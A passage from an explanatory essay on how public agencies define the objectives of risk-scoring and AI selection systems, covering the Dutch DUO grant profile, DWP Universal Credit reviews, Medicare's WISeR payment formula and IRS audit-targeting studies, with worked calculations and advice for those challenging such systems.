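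A bigger obstacle is that the GDPR right of access to information about automated decisions covers only those with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies reply that a person makes the decision, and that selecting someone for a check does not yet decide anything about their benefit. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. It is less clear whether this reasoning extends to inspectors who work down a ranked list. The GDPR also lets governments restrict access to protect tax and social security enforcement.

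### The file that regulators can read

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring a written objective. Under Annex IV, the technical file for a high-risk system must state what the system is "designed to optimise for". It must also give the main design choices, the reasons for them, and the trade-offs the developers accepted.

The public has no right under the Act to read the file. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed, must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can examine it, as can bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, if they need it for their work. A claimants' group would have to persuade one of these bodies to examine the file, or try a freedom-of-information request and expect a dispute about confidentiality.

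The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the systems relevant here, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The original Act allowed until August 2030 for systems that authorities were already using. Software that selects taxpayers for audit will mostly fall outside the high-risk list. Software that only carries out rules written by people will also fall outside it, because the Act does not treat such software as AI.

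### One student's score

That last exclusion would probably have covered a Dutch system that did a great deal of damage. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch education agency, DUO, scored students who received a higher grant because they said they lived away from their parents. It wanted to find those who did not really live at their registered address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, reproduce the complete scoring tables, so anyone can repeat the calculation:

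risk score = *R*₁ × (*R*₂ + *R*₃).

*R*₁ depends on the type of education, from 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training to 0.8 for university. *R*₂ depends on age and distance from the parents' address. *R*₃ adds as many as 30 points for some older students, depending on their registered ages and how long they have lived away from home.

Take a 19-year-old in upper vocational training who lives 1.5 kilometres from her parents. Her *R*₁ is 1.1, her *R*₂ is 85, and at her age there is no adjustment. Her score is 1.1 × 85 = 93.5, which the table rounds to 94. Anything from 80 upwards meant "very high risk". The same tables give these scores to other 19-year-olds:

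| | 1.5 km from parents | 15 km | 30 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper vocational | 94 (very high) | 44 (medium) | 28 (low) |
| University | 68 (high) | 32 (low) | 20 (low) |

The formula does not use any recorded outcomes, whereas a trained model would have drawn its weights from the results of past checks. Somebody decided that an upper vocational student should score 37.5% more than a university student of the same age at the same distance. Every value of *R*₂ is a multiple of five, which also suggests judgement rather than estimation. Holstege and colleagues call the system rule-based and say that it "lacked justification". In such a case it is useful to request the reason for each weight, including who proposed it and what evidence they had, but pointless to request the loss function or the training data.

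DUO could not have defended the weights by pointing to the cheats it caught, because an agency finds more cheats in a group it checks more often. Suppose 5% of vocational students and 5% of university students give a false address, and the agency checks 300 vocational students and 100 university students. It will find about 15 vocational cheats and five university ones, and might conclude that vocational students cheat more. Across 2014 and 2019 almost 299,000 students received the grant, but the real outcome was known for only 3,179, whom DUO had reviewed by hand.

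The tables also show that DUO treated missing information much like a low risk, a choice that a summary would probably have left out. A student whose distance from her parents was unknown scored zero, whatever her age or education. In 2014 this applied to 34,050 students, and DUO gave them low priority for checks.

Even complete scoring tables do not show who gets checked, so Holstege and colleagues also needed figures from the national statistics office. They grouped the students of 2014 by the characteristics in the profile. In the group with the highest scores, half the students counted as high risk and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In the group with the lowest scores, the shares were 3% and 10%. The minister apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination and announced 61 million euros in compensation.

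A challenger who wants similar figures should ask for totals by group, calculated from the full records, rather than an anonymised extract. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated outside audits of two models in *Access Denied* and found that stripping down or anonymising individual records can make estimates of group differences unreliable.

### Whether disclosure helps cheats

When agencies refuse to disclose what a system optimises, they usually argue that people would game it. According to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*, the most senior official at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told a parliamentary committee that publishing too much could help fraudsters. The US tax agency also keeps its method of selecting returns confidential.

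The argument has some force, and the Dutch profile shows where. Suppose a cheat faces a probability *p* of being checked and would lose *L* if caught. By changing some fact at a cost *c* the cheat can lower the probability to *p′*. The change is worth making if

(*p* − *p′*)*L* > *c*.

A student who invents an address can invent one 15 kilometres away as easily as one nearby, so *c* is close to zero. If the vocational student in the example had the tables, she would know that the more distant address cuts her score from 94 to 44. An honest student would have to move house to get the same reduction. DUO therefore had a good reason to keep the distance weights secret while the profile was in use.

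The reason does not apply to the rest of the checklist. Students cannot change their age, and few would change course to avoid a check. A cheat would learn nothing new from the target, since every applicant knows the grant is for students who live away from home. A threshold in the target is a partial exception because a cheat could stay just below it, but doing so would limit the amount taken. The number of checks might reassure cheats if it is very low, so an agency could publish it a year late. Once an agency has retired a system, it has hardly any reason to keep the details secret unless the next system uses the same weights.

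British tribunals have accepted the argument that disclosing selection criteria would help people game the system. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, sought the criteria that an automated Home Office tool uses to pick out possible sham marriages. It lost, and the Upper Tribunal dismissed its appeal in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), rejecting the complaints that the lower tribunal had lacked evidence or been irrational. But the charity already knew what the tool was looking for, so the case is a strong precedent for hiding which facts raise a score and a much weaker one for refusing to define the target.

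An agency can also measure gaming. DWP sends staff a mixture of flagged and randomly chosen requests for advances without telling them which is which. If fraudsters learned to obtain low scores, fraud among the random requests would stay the same or rise while the model found less of it, and the "three times" figure would fall. An agency with such a control group should be able to provide evidence for its fears of gaming. It could release the target first and watch the figure for a year before deciding whether to release the rest.

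### The Universal Credit test of 2026

DWP is now testing a model in a much larger area, its Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether people already on Universal Credit receive the correct amount. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from a British advice organisation, explains that a case at risk of being incorrect may involve too much money, too little, or fraud. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that DWP was testing an AI model to select claims for these reviews, with staff making all the decisions.

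Four weeks earlier, the MP Ben Spencer had received a reply to some of the right questions. He had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and stated that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation".

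The answer can be accurate but of little use, because a review is not a fraud investigation, though it may lead to one. An earlier answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* had a similar qualification, that the advances model was the only one "deployed at scale in live service". Currie and Spring list four others that DWP had been piloting, covering undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing and capital. A follow-up question should therefore name reviews as well as investigations, and pilots as well as live systems.

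In the October answer, DWP listed the reviews among the activities that support a commitment to save £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31. That commitment is a performance indicator, and it is in tension with the aim of finding people who receive too little. If DWP built the model to serve it, DWP would have reason to rank overpayments above underpayments of the same size. Describing the model as a way of selecting claims for review doesn't establish whether DWP did so.

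It is also unclear how the training cases were selected. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, states that automation was already selecting people for these reviews, and that they then had to supply documents with little explanation. If the new model learned from the results of those reviews, it has the selective labels problem. DWP could settle this by disclosing how many of the training cases were randomly selected. It could settle the question of the target by stating whether a past underpayment counted as a 1 or a 0.

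## Who chose the objective and on what authority

A challenger who knows that a benefit office searches only for overpayments still has to find the person who could change what it searches for. Usually several people shared in that choice, and each left different records.

| Who | What they decide | Where to find a record |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The agency's purpose, powers and budget | Statutes, debates, spending laws |
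| Ministry | Savings targets and performance indicators | Budget papers, published commitments, letters to the agency |
| Agency managers | Which task gets software, what counts as success, how many checks to fund | Business cases, minutes, impact assessments |
| Data scientists | How to code past cases, which facts to use, whom to score | Labelling scripts, data descriptions, project messages |
| Contractor | Whatever the contract leaves open | Tender, contract, amendments, invoices |

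People at the top leave the most formal records, but those lower down often decide more of what the system does. For example, the British government's savings target for fraud, error and debt is public, but the rule for classifying past underpayments may be recorded only in a line of code.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda on building fairer models, divides the data scientists' part into three decisions: selecting the prediction target, the inputs, and the "prediction universe" (the set of cases the model will score). A benefit model that scores only people who already receive money will never find anyone whom the office wrongly refused, whatever its target.

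### How an aim becomes a target

Researchers have seldom watched people make these decisions. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes one case, from a private company. One of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce business and conducted more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who were looking for a loan. Its project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

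CarCorp staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the person, so the task became matching people to dealers. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed, and the others had little reason to start, so the data scientists declared the task impossible.

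The team then turned to credit scores. CarCorp had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because the law required each person's consent to obtain exact scores. The ranges also differed between suppliers. The business analysts proposed a threshold of 500, because market research and, to some extent, word of mouth suggested that a score above it greatly improved the chance of a loan. The model would therefore predict whether a person's score was above or below 500.

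Even then, the models did little better than a coin toss at separating the many people who fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the line. Free tax data by postcode did not help. The team considered buying data from a credit bureau but decided against it because they could not tell whether the data would be useful without paying first. Two months later the company halted the project.

The aim was "quality" throughout, but the people who stood to gain changed. Someone with a score of 480 could still reach a dealer who had financed similar customers under the matching version, whereas under the second version CarCorp would have sent that person to no dealer. The second version might also have helped some customers by introducing them to dealers who had rejected people like them out of prejudice. Passi and Barocas report that the staff never explicitly debated such ethical consequences.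 The available data, the cost of more data and the demands of the business had far more influence.

This is one project in one company, although similar dynamics appeared in other projects there. A public agency must answer to a statute and often has better records, but it still has to build its target from outcomes already recorded, as Amsterdam did when it trained a model on its staff's past judgements. A challenger should therefore ask what the team tried first and why it stopped. If data was missing, the agency may be able to collect it now. If the price was too high, the challenger can ask who decided that a better target was not worth the money.

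### Delegation to a machine

Under the US Constitution, Congress may give an agency power to make decisions only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This requirement is called the nondelegation doctrine. Courts apply it leniently, and have accepted principles as loose as acting in the public interest. An agency that relies on machine learning may seem to have passed its power on to something that nobody elected or appointed.

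*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that government agencies' use of learning algorithms can be lawful. People must state the objective mathematically before an algorithm can run, so the software finds a way to reach the objective but does not choose it. An objective precise enough to program is also much more definite than many of the principles that courts have accepted when Congress delegates power.

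In *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, a short summary of their case in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese and Lehr defend machine learning on the condition that it is "deployed appropriately by responsible human officials". They also hold that the basic terms of the objective function "will always remain disclosable", even where freedom-of-information law exempts other details. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai advise officials to ask whether a planned use meets the preconditions for AI and whether the tool is likely to do better than the existing process.

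The weak point is the assumption that an identifiable, responsible official specified the objective. At CarCorp, a manager supplied the word "quality", analysts proposed the figure of 500, and a data scientist put it into the model. If CarCorp had been a public agency, its head could have taken formal responsibility for the result without hearing of that figure. That might satisfy a court concerned with constitutional limits on delegation, but it is much less useful to someone who wants the figure changed and needs to know whose reasons to dispute.

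Disclosure of "basic terms" has a similar weakness, because an agency could call "requests likely to be fraudulent" a basic term without disclosing how it defines fraud. Coglianese and Lehr's argument is strongest when the objective is a written sentence, with a date and the name of the official who approved it.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed part of this question in *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement*, which it adopted on 12 December 2024. The recommendation covers tools that agencies use to detect, investigate and prosecute breaches of the law. ACUS says it sets out policies, practices and organisational structures that agencies can adopt to enforce the law fairly, accurately and efficiently. ACUS also repeats its earlier concern that such tools may displace human judgement and discretion.

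In the essay *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*, Nowacki (2025), the Conference's deputy research director, argues that these practices will help agencies keep their tools in line with their statutory mandates. The Conference can only advise, so a challenger cannot enforce the recommendation, but can reasonably ask an agency which of the practices it adopted and who is in charge of them. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency can also conflict, and somebody in the agency still has to decide how much each should count.

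### Medicare's contract

When an agency hires a company, the payment terms can work as an objective even if nothing in the contract covers how to train a model. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and some disabled people, is an example. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Under WISeR, technology companies in six states use AI and other software to review certain treatments that doctors propose, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

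CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) shows that CMS chose the treatments subject to review partly for their potential savings, but tried to leave out those where a delay could endanger the patient. For the chosen treatments, a doctor may ask for approval first or treat the patient and have a company review the claim before Medicare pays.

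The authority comes from section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which allows the health secretary to test new ways of paying for care that reduce spending while preserving or improving quality, and to waive some other legal requirements to do so. Congress therefore set the two aims, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) decided how much each would matter to the companies when it wrote the payment formula.

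CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the formula. For each refusal of a request that qualifies, the company receives

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*.

*B* is the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state when a patient had the treatment, excluding the patient's share. The discount *d* accounts for savings the company did not cause. It is the proportion of such claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The multiplier *q* is 1 for a quality score of at least 85%, 0.95 for a score from 60% to 84%, and 0.9 below that. If the doctor has already treated the patient, the amount on the claim replaces the benchmark.

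Suppose the benchmark is 4,000 dollars, the discount is 3% and the company has a high quality score. A refusal that stands earns the company 4,000 × 0.97 × 0.25 = 970 dollars, and an approval earns it nothing. Now suppose it receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 fail Medicare's criteria. A careful company refuses only those 100, while a strict one also refuses 100 that it should have approved. Doctors successfully resubmit or appeal 60 of these wrongly refused requests and give up on the other 40.

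| | Careful | Strict, best quality score | Strict, worst quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that stand | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| Payment for each | $970 | $970 | $873 |
| Total payment | $97,000 | $135,800 | $122,220 |

Even with the worst score, the strict company earns 25,220 dollars more, or 22,220 dollars more if every reversal costs it 50 dollars in extra work. The multiplier can remove at most a tenth of the payment, so being strict earns the company more once 12 of the 100 wrongful refusals stand, not counting the cost of reversals.

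A company that got half its refusals wrong would presumably attract auditors, but smaller shifts are harder to notice. If it wrongly refused only 20 requests and eight of those refusals stood, it would earn an extra 7,760 dollars while deciding 98% of requests correctly, and might well keep its best score. This could happen without anyone training a model to refuse care, if managers choosing between two versions of the software, or two cut-offs, simply preferred the one that brings in more money.

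The formula similarly directs attention to more expensive treatments. Refusing a 400-dollar treatment earns a tenth as much as refusing a 4,000-dollar one, though the refusal may matter just as much to the patient.

CMS also requires the companies to exempt doctors and suppliers who have made at least ten requests and had 90% of them approved. The exemption lasts at least a year, during which the company saves the cost of reviewing their requests but loses the income from any it would have refused. The company's own decisions determine who reaches 90%.

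### Safeguards, objections and the government's reply

CMS maintains that the design discourages wrongful refusals. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits whether decisions follow Medicare's existing criteria. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense, but the company can earn only one payment for the same patient and treatment. It earns nothing for a refusal that a doctor or patient overturns, and must repay any money it has already received for it. CMS can also withhold all payment or remove a company from the programme.

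These constraints matter because the clinician's time makes a refusal more expensive than an approval, and the threat of removal could outweigh anything in the table. But when the doctor or patient gives up, the company pays nothing for resubmissions or appeals. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many wrongful refusals the audits catch and what CMS does about them. CMS says the quality adjustment reflects accuracy and timeliness, and that it may use further measures later. Patients' health, the other half of what Congress asked for, does not yet appear to affect the payment directly.

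The American Medical Association raised the main objection before the programme began, warning CMS that paying companies according to the volume of services they refused created a clear risk that patients would lose necessary care. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that doctors and patients were calling the trial "horrendous", while federal officials said that prior approval could reduce fraud and contain costs.

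In its request for applications, CMS cites an earlier requirement for advance approval of five outpatient treatments, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections. Medicare spent $51 million on these treatments in the second half of 2019 and $35 million in the second half of 2023. An evaluation of a similar scheme for routine ambulance journeys found no harm to quality or access. But under those schemes, doctors applied to Medicare's ordinary contractors, whose pay for reviewing claims depends on their costs. The results therefore support requiring approval in advance, but are much weaker evidence for paying reviewers a share of what they refuse.

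Documents from the first months of Medicare's AI prior authorization experiment show serious administrative failures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the records in March 2026. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents about 1,000 pages that EFF obtained and reports widespread delays and refusals, along with accounts of harm to patients. EFF published more records in October.

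Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, though its agreement allowed only three. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington state, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. CMS also threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, in Ohio, because its online portal was late.

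The letters prove that CMS was watching the companies, and Genzeon replied that it had resolved most causes of its backlog. As Hanson notes, the letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care. They also cannot separate the effect of the payment formula from that of a rushed start. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two. Those delays are a heavy burden on patients, but a company earns nothing by being slow, so better evidence about the formula would come from comparing refusals that stand with an independent review of the same requests.

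Members of Congress objected to how CMS had introduced the programme as well as to its effects. Four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress first. The health department replied that its notice was only guidance, that companies took part voluntarily, and that Medicare's criteria had not changed.

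GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision of 12 May, rejects this defence. GAO found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the ordinary contractors to the technology companies, because the contractors must follow the companies' decisions. Doctors in the six states had no way to keep the old process. GAO also relied on a 1982 case about home nursing payments, in which judges held that changing who decides can substantially affect people's rights. CMS should therefore have sent the notice to Congress before it took effect.

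GAO did not rule on whether the payment formula was lawful or wise, but its reasoning exposes a gap in the usual defence of delegation. A company that runs an algorithm has income to protect, even though the algorithm does not, and CMS gave these companies a financial interest in the result. Medicare already pays some auditors a share of the overpayments they recover, but GAO distinguishes those auditors because they review claims only after Medicare has paid.

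The decision opened a quick route to repeal, but a Senate motion to take up the resolution failed 46 to 50 in July. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines. A month earlier the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on federal money for WISeR, but the bill containing it stalled. In early December 2026 the programme is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

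### Who could change it tomorrow

A challenger can make practical use of the chain by asking who could change the objective tomorrow, and by what procedure. For WISeR, the answer depends on the part of the objective.

| What might change | Who could change it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The company's software and its settings | The company | An internal decision, subject to CMS's rules and audits |
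| The discount for earlier refusals | CMS | Written notice to the companies |
| The list of treatments | CMS | Written notice to the companies |
| The payment method | CMS and the companies | An amendment to their agreement |
| The programme's existence | Congress | A repeal resolution, which the president can veto, or a spending law |

CMS has already used some of these powers. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in April 2026 CMS announced a delay for two of the treatments, including deep brain stimulation. The version history of CMS's guide shows that an amendment to the agreement had changed the payment method by 23 December 2025, nine days before reviews began. Doctors and patients are not parties to that agreement.

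A good answer names an office, a document and anyone the office must consult first. In France the national benefit fund could revise its own 600-euro target, but in Arkansas a court stopped a new home-care formula because the state had not properly consulted the public. If an agency replies that the objective is "in the model", the challenger should ask who approves new versions. If it replies that the objective is in a contract, the renewal date matters, because the agency can then change the terms without breaching the contract. The first WISeR agreements, for example, end on 31 December 2028.

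## Testing what a different objective would do

An agency accused of checking one group too often can usually blame something other than its objective. The group may make more mistakes, the agency's records about it may be poor, or the model may predict badly. A challenger who wants a new objective therefore needs evidence that the new objective would change who gets checked. Two studies of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, show how to get this evidence.

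### Changing one thing at a time

The tester takes cases whose outcomes the agency already knows, picks the same number under each objective, and compares the people picked. Let *vᵢ* be the value that an objective gives to case *i*, such as the benefit overpaid or the total error. Let *aᵢ* be 1 if the office checks the case and 0 if not. With *K* checks available, the task is to

maximise Σ *aᵢvᵢ*, subject to Σ *aᵢ* = *K*.

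The solution is to rank the cases by *v*, their value under the old objective, and take the top *K*. The tester then replaces *v* with the values under the other objective, keeps everything else the same, and compares the two lists. If they contain much the same people, the choice between those two objectives doesn't explain the burden. The cases should come from random audits, because the results of ordinary checks leave out people who weren't selected under the old objective.

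The comparison is worth running twice. The first run ranks cases by their true values, as if the agency had a perfect forecaster, which researchers call an oracle. This run has no prediction error, so any difference between the lists comes from the objectives. The second run uses forecasts from models of the same type, trained on the same facts. If a gap between groups is wider with forecasts than with the oracle, the model or its data are adding to it.

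### Estimating race from names and addresses

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. If the credit exceeds the tax they owe, the IRS pays them the difference. The study used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, 780,000 ordinary audits, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

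The IRS does not collect data on race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from a first name *F*, a surname *S* and a small neighbourhood *G*. Bayes' rule gives

P(Black | *F*, *S*, *G*) ∝ P(*F* | Black) × P(*S* | Black) × P(*G* | Black) × P(Black).

They did the same for "not Black" and scaled the two results to add up to 1. The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each racial group, which is probably false. But when the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, which include race, the estimates were reasonably accurate.

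A taxpayer with a 60% probability of being Black can't be assigned wholly to either group, so the study measured the gap in audit rates in two ways. The probabilistic method counts 60% of that taxpayer's return in the Black group and 40% in the non-Black group. The linear method fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1 and uses the line's slope as the gap.

Suppose there are two neighbourhoods of equal size, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black. In the first, the agency audits 3.3% of Black and 1.3% of non-Black taxpayers, and in the second 2.7% and 0.7%. The true gap between Black and non-Black audit rates across both neighbourhoods is 2.36 percentage points. A researcher who sees only the neighbourhoods' overall rates, 2.9% and 1.1%, would estimate a gap of 1.08 points with the probabilistic method and 3.0 with the linear one. The probabilistic estimate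 is too low because the method treats Black and non-Black taxpayers in the same neighbourhood as if they were audited at the same rate. Both groups are audited more often in the first neighbourhood, and the linear method overestimates the gap because it attributes that difference to race.

The true value lies between the two figures if two conditions hold, as in the example. The first is that the agency audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The second is that, within each race, audit rates rise with the estimated probability. The North Carolina records supported both conditions, and voter records from six other states gave similar results.

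By the two methods' estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers nationally at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. The researchers found comparable gaps in 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers more often partly because they claim the EITC more often, and it audited 1.45% of claimants but only 0.31% of everyone else. In the main calculation, this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap, while racial differences in audit rates among claimants accounted for 70% to 73%. Other ways of dividing up the gap put that second share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others.

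### Overclaimed credits or all missing tax

Perhaps Black claimants simply owed more. To check this, Elzayn and colleagues combined the ordinary audits with the random ones. For a group *j* and an amount of unreported tax *k*,

audit rate at *k* = (audit rate of *j*) × (share of *j*'s audited returns at *k*) ÷ (share of all *j*'s returns at *k*).

If the agency audits 3% of a group's returns, and returns with a certain amount of unreported tax make up 10% of the group's returns but 20% of its audited returns, then people at that amount are audited at twice the group's overall rate, or 6%. The estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants at every level of unreported tax, so differences in what people owed could not fully explain the gap.

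The researchers then changed the objective. They used the random audits of EITC claimants, kept the number of audits at 1.45% of claimants, and ranked the returns in four ways. Two rankings counted all unreported tax. The other two counted only overclaims of three refundable credits, which the IRS pays even to people who owe no tax. The rates below come from the probabilistic method, which probably understates the gaps.

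| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average unreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Overclaimed credits, forecast | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, oracle | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| All unreported tax, forecast | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All unreported tax, oracle | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

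Changing the objective reverses the gap, with or without prediction errors. It also raises the amount of unreported tax the audits find, so an agency cannot defend the credit target solely by saying it wants to find as much unreported tax as possible.

The reversal happens because the two objectives target different mistakes. Credits often depend on children, and a parent who wrongly claims a child can lose thousands of dollars. The random audits found errors about dependants on an estimated 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of others'. One likely reason is that the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

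The largest amounts of unreported tax come from people with substantial business income who hide so much of it that they appear to qualify for the EITC. The law caps the credit they can overclaim but not the tax they can owe on hidden income, so a ranking by overclaimed credits mostly misses them. About 0.21% of non-Black claimants were in the top 1% for hidden business income, compared with 0.05% of Black claimants.

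The table also shows that better data could close less than half of the gap if the objective stayed the same. Even with perfect forecasts of overclaimed credits, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in the actual audits. Some errors do seem to be more common for Black taxpayers. For example, the IRS uses birth certificate data to check whether a child belongs on a return, and the father's details are missing more often for the children they claim.

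A simulation can show what an objective would do, but not whether the agency uses it. The IRS keeps its selection models confidential, so the study relied on three pieces of indirect evidence. Government documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for people who do not qualify for refundable credits. The simulated credit ranking produced a gap close to the one in actual audits. Actual audits were also much more closely associated with forecasts of overclaimed credits than with forecasts of all unreported tax. Together, these findings make a strong case that the objective is a major cause of the gap.

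### What the other objective would cost

Ordinary audits of EITC returns with substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $369.70 in staff time, against $23.09 for other EITC returns. Changing the objective from finding overclaimed credits to finding all unreported tax would raise the share of audits that involve such income from 3% to 93%. These figures imply that the average cost per audit would rise from about $33 to $345. Even with forecasts, however, each audit would uncover about $4,200 more.

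The IRS could still object that it has a fixed budget. By the same averages, audits aimed at credits find about $178 for each dollar spent, while audits aimed at all unreported tax find about $29. The objection weakens if the agency has to examine returns thoroughly. If costs are based on the time auditors spent on random audits, which cover nearly every issue on a return, they become about $290 and $1,050, and audits aimed at credits find roughly twice as much per dollar instead of six times as much.

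Elzayn and colleagues also ran a version that kept the share of business returns at its actual level, so the agency would not need many more specialist auditors. Ranking by all unreported tax then selected more Black claimants than before, but still fewer than the credit ranking or the IRS's actual audits. A challenger could therefore first propose changing the objective within each type of return, without asking for a tenfold rise in the cost of each audit.

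The study compares Black taxpayers with everyone else and does not examine other groups. Its simulations maximise the money found, while a tax office may also want to deter evasion or spare honest people from audits. The simulations cover only EITC claimants, so they can't show what would happen if the IRS changed its objective for all taxpayers.

### Whether tax is missing, or how much

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, also tested a different target, but for all individual taxpayers and with income groups in place of race. They compared models that predict whether a taxpayer has understated the tax due by more than $200 (classification) with models that predict the amount understated (regression). They trained the models on three quarters of the random audits and tested them on the rest. Each model could select 0.644% of taxpayers, or about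 1.1 million a year, which was the average audit rate from 2010 to 2014.

| Model and target | Unreported tax found per year | Audits with no significant error | Audit cost | Who it selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, whether | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion | Roughly more at higher incomes |
| Random forest, whether | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion | Lower-middle and middle incomes |
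| Random forest, how much | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion | Nearly always more at higher incomes |

A random forest combines many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns than the simple classifier, which resembles the IRS's traditional method. The random forest was much better at finding returns with an error, but it found half as much money and selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. Richer people's errors are often larger but harder to predict, and the size of an error makes no difference to a model that predicts only whether one exists.

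When the researchers used the same type of model to predict the amount, it found more than three times as much unreported tax and shifted audits towards richer taxpayers. The drawback is that the number of audits finding no significant error would rise from roughly 39,000 to 262,000 a year, out of about 1.1 million (third column). These additional audits would fall more on people with higher incomes, who can generally afford them more easily, but a fair assessment of the change still has to count them.

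Raising the threshold for a significant error is a poor substitute for predicting the amount. At $1,000 the random forest selected much the same income groups as before, and at $5,000 it concentrated even more on lower incomes. At $10,000 it switched almost entirely to high incomes and found about $10 billion, but 64% of its audits found no significant error. Some of those audits may still have found several thousand dollars, because the study counts an error as significant only if it reaches the threshold. A challenger seeking to replace a target like the French 600 euros should test several thresholds, because the burden may not shift steadily as the threshold rises.

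Black and colleagues also tried to correct the classifier without changing its target. They trained it to give people who understated their tax the same chance of selection in every income group. The amount of understated tax it found fell to $0.69 billion, and the chances were still unequal among the few returns that the model ranked highest. Another version required audit rates to stay level or rise with income. This reduced the amount found only slightly, but the total was still only $3 billion, less than a third of what the model that predicted amounts found. An agency that offers a fairness correction in place of a new target should have to show results for both.

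### When the budget is in dollars

Those comparisons fixed the number of audits, although the versions cost very different amounts. The results changed when Black and colleagues instead fixed the budget at $125 million, their estimate of average annual spending on audits, and assumed the IRS would work down each ranking until the money ran out. Audits chosen by the random forest that predicted whether tax was missing found $3.7 billion. Those chosen by the one that predicted the amount found only $2.2 billion, because the money went on a small number of expensive audits.

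A manager who wanted the best return on audit costs would instead divide each predicted amount by the cost of the audit. Suppose one audit costs $1,000 and should find $20,000, while another costs $25 and should find $2,000. The cheaper audit should find $80 per dollar spent, compared with $20 for the expensive one. A budget of $1,000 would cover 40 of the cheaper audits, which should find $80,000 in total, but 40 households would have to produce their papers instead of one.

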